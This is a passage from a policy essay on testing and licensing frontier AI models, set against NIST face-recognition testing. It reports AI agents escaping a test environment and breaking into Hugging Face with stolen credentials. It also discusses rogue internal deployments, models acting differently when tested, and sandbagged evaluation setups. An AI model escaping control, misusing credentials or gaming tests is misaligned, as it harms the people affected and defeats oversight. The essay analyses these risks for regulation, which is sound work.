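A developer could also avoid a release test by keeping a model for its own staff, which would be harder for a face-recognition company that depends on selling its software. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes tests of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concludes that AI agents used inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. A rule that applied only at release would miss this risk, and might even increase it by giving developers a reason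 to use powerful models internally for longer.

### A few developers and one pass mark

NIST's verification table lists 451 developers. If one drops out, buyers still have hundreds of others, so NIST can be strict. Only a few companies make the most advanced AI models. An agency that rejected one of them might lose the best product for some of its work, and a government that blocked one might worry about helping a foreign competitor. An AI developer therefore has more power to bargain over a test than any face-recognition vendor had.

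A ranking rewards improvement at every level, since the company in 200th place can still move up to 150th, but a pass mark rewards only the improvement that gets a model past it. A developer just below the mark will therefore work hard on whatever the test measures, while one safely above it gains nothing from doing better.

A pass mark also makes retries valuable. Suppose an unsafe model has a one-in-five chance of passing through luck, and its developer may submit five slightly different versions. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

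1 − 0.8^5 = 67%

A developer may want a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, such as the hacking test in the June framework, to avoid extra scrutiny and delay. It could lower its score without obvious cheating, for instance by submitting an early version of the model or recommending a setup that gives the model too little time to reason. No developer is known to have done this, but the framework is unpublished, so outsiders would be unlikely to find out. The best protection is for evaluators to choose the setup themselves and try hard to get the model's best performance, which takes skill and time.

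Mistakes also do more harm in licensing than in purchasing. An agency that wrongly rejects a model can buy another, and the developer can sell to someone else. A regulator's mistake affects everyone, either by keeping a safe model off the market or by exposing the public to a dangerous one. Evidence that is good enough for choosing a supplier may therefore be too weak to justify a ban or a license.

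### Evaluators who need an invitation

NIST needs one file and its own photographs to test face-recognition software. An evaluator judging whether a developer controls its AI models may need the models, records of what they did and conversations with staff. The developer decides who gets access to all of these.

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. According to an extract from METR's report in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, focusing on one week of the agents' activity.

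OpenAI had planned for a two-day visit and invited the investigators back twice when they needed more data. But they couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and locked away. METR stated that, apart from the removals it noted, OpenAI had taken out nothing important to METR's conclusions. This is much better than having only OpenAI's account of the incident, but OpenAI still decided how long the investigators stayed and which models they could use.

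For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, which studied four companies' internal models, the companies could decide which confidential evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. For its October review of Anthropic's risk report, METR accepted weaker terms that let Anthropic veto publication. An evaluator that has to negotiate access for each evaluation can't insist on the same terms every time.

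An evaluator that hopes to be invited back also has a reason to go easy on the developer. METR's published criticism suggests it has resisted that temptation so far, perhaps because its reputation depends on candor. But if a favorable report became worth billions in sales, developers would have a much stronger reason to look for a more lenient evaluator.

A law compelling access would free government evaluators from this dependence, but not from the political pressure that critics already fear at CAISI. An administration feuding with one developer and friendly with another could press evaluators to treat them differently.

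### The dismissals at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the two sides disagree about whether Korbak's contact with METR played a part in the dismissals.

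Korbak says OpenAI explained orally, not in writing, that the dismissal was "because of the way I communicated with METR". Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job. Wang reports a different reason, opening an executive's e-mail. Wang says that OpenAI had granted this access for recruiting and that its technical staff never acted on a request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

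OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune there was a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

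The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what information the three mishandled, and the three have an obvious interest in having their version believed. OpenAI could also be right that Korbak broke a rule even if the breach involved METR, since a company can reasonably limit what its employees tell outsiders.

In a joint letter, the three say they fear that OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. Even if that never happens, other employees may now say less to evaluators because they don't know which conversations could get them fired. A law or contract could reduce employees' fear by listing what they may share with an evaluator and forbidding the company to punish anyone who keeps to the list.

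### Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would require independent evaluators to periodically assess leading developers and their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

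Even with the ban on paying for results, a developer that disliked this year's report could hire a different evaluator next year. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would set standards for evaluators.

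The Federation of American Scientists wants assessors whom developers don't pay. The research centers it proposes for checking the NSA's assessments would qualify, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. Agencies would still make the final decision. This arrangement would remove the developers' influence, but the centers the federation names work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be checking their own sponsor's work.

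Anthropic's draft puts even tighter limits on acting on what evaluators find. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluator. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. According to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

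The case for involving a court is stronger than some critics acknowledge, because the government withdrew two of Anthropic's models in June without published criteria. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino argues that the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse", but accepts that the bar for using it can't be so high that nobody ever does. Cimino adds that the damage threshold came from California law.

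Mowshowitz would let the government halt a model first and argue in court afterwards, because some catastrophes can't be undone. That order makes sense if the court hears the case within days. A developer whose model was wrongly halted would then lose some sales, but people could die if the government waited too long to halt a dangerous model.

The draft would also override some state AI laws, including laws that states could otherwise strengthen as the technology changed. Hashim says it has good provisions on company security and on models that escape control. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the wording to leave states a larger role, including in setting standards for evaluators. On December 7, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal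 Legislative Text* (2026).

### Rules for using a result

Good rules can make a misleading result less useful, even though they can't remove these pressures. The Policing Project, which studies how to regulate the police, makes some of the most concrete proposals in two checklists for legislators.

**Rules should state the test conditions and limit both kinds of error.** The Policing Project's *Regulating Face Recognition Technology*, written for Congress, would let agencies buy only software that had done well in NIST's tests on low-quality photographs. Those results are more useful than a score on mugshots, but its checklist requires "high accuracy" without giving a number. For an AI model, the test conditions include its instructions, tools, reasoning time and safeguards. A rule that limits harmful actions also needs to set a minimum for useful work. Otherwise a model that refused every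 task would pass, just as software that matched everybody with everybody would have met Virginia's 98 percent minimum.

**Each test result should be tied to a specific version.** The same checklist calls for NIST to test the algorithms that companies actually sell to the police. If an AI developer releases its model as a file, a buyer can confirm that it has the tested version by comparing checksums, short codes that change if the file does. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the buyer has to rely on the contract. The buyer can also ask the model the same private questions every month and investigate if the answers change more than chance would explain.

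**Agencies should test AI models again after updates.** The Policing Project's *Law Enforcement Use of Face Recognition Technology*, a checklist for states, requires vendors to supply updates that keep accuracy high, and agencies to test their systems at least once a year. Yearly tests would be too infrequent for AI, since a developer may replace a model several times a year. The 30 days' notice in GSA's June draft would give an agency time for a short test of each change, with a full test for major ones. Urgent security fixes should be installed first and tested afterwards.

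**Testing the system in use.** Both checklists recommend that independent experts run or design the yearly tests. An agency that uses an AI model could have experts review a random sample of its real work, with private information removed. Real work also gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested, so its behavior may be more typical.

Every result should be published. Singh and colleagues would forbid developers to withdraw a score after submission. The Policing Project wants results in language ordinary readers can understand. An AI result should also include the number of runs and attempts, so that readers can tell a reliable score from a lucky one.

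**Participation should not replace a test.** Neither checklist would allow an exemption like Colorado's, because each requires both good NIST results and a test of the system in use. An AI law could repeat Colorado's mistake by exempting any developer that had signed an access agreement with CAISI or hired a registered evaluator, whatever the evaluator found.

### What the rules would cost

Thorough tests are expensive. METR estimates that its investigation of one week at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI paid for. A small agency couldn't afford anything similar. The Policing Project proposes that each state put all its police face recognition under a single agency, which could pay for one good test instead of having every department arrange its own. States could share tests of AI models in the same way, though a shared test can't cover every office's tools and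 instructions.

Large companies can bear these costs more easily. A $2 million evaluation would take 0.02 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 20 percent for one that earns $10 million. NIST avoids this problem by charging nothing. A government could do the same for AI, or require expensive tests only for the most capable models, which few small companies can afford to build. Equal access matters too, since the Arena charged nobody for private tests but let some companies run many more than others.

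Delay is harder to avoid. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the time that outside assessors would add is manageable, because the research centers already have secure facilities and staff. But a developer that changed its model every month could never finish a 30-day test before the next change. Delay can also harm the public, for example by holding back a model that would help hospitals find weaknesses in their computers before criminals do. A fixed deadline would limit the delay, but it would also reward a developer for handing over records slowly, so the time an evaluator spends waiting for records should not count toward the deadline.

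Publishing results can also be dangerous. Police departments use face-recognition scores to choose software, and a terrorist could use a ranking of models by their skill with biological weapons in the same way. Evaluators could keep the questions, the successful attacks and perhaps the exact scores secret, while publishing the rules, the version tested and the decision. They could release more once the developer had fixed the weaknesses. Somebody independent of both the developer and the agency would still need to see the secret material, or either of them could hide an embarrassing result by calling it dangerous.
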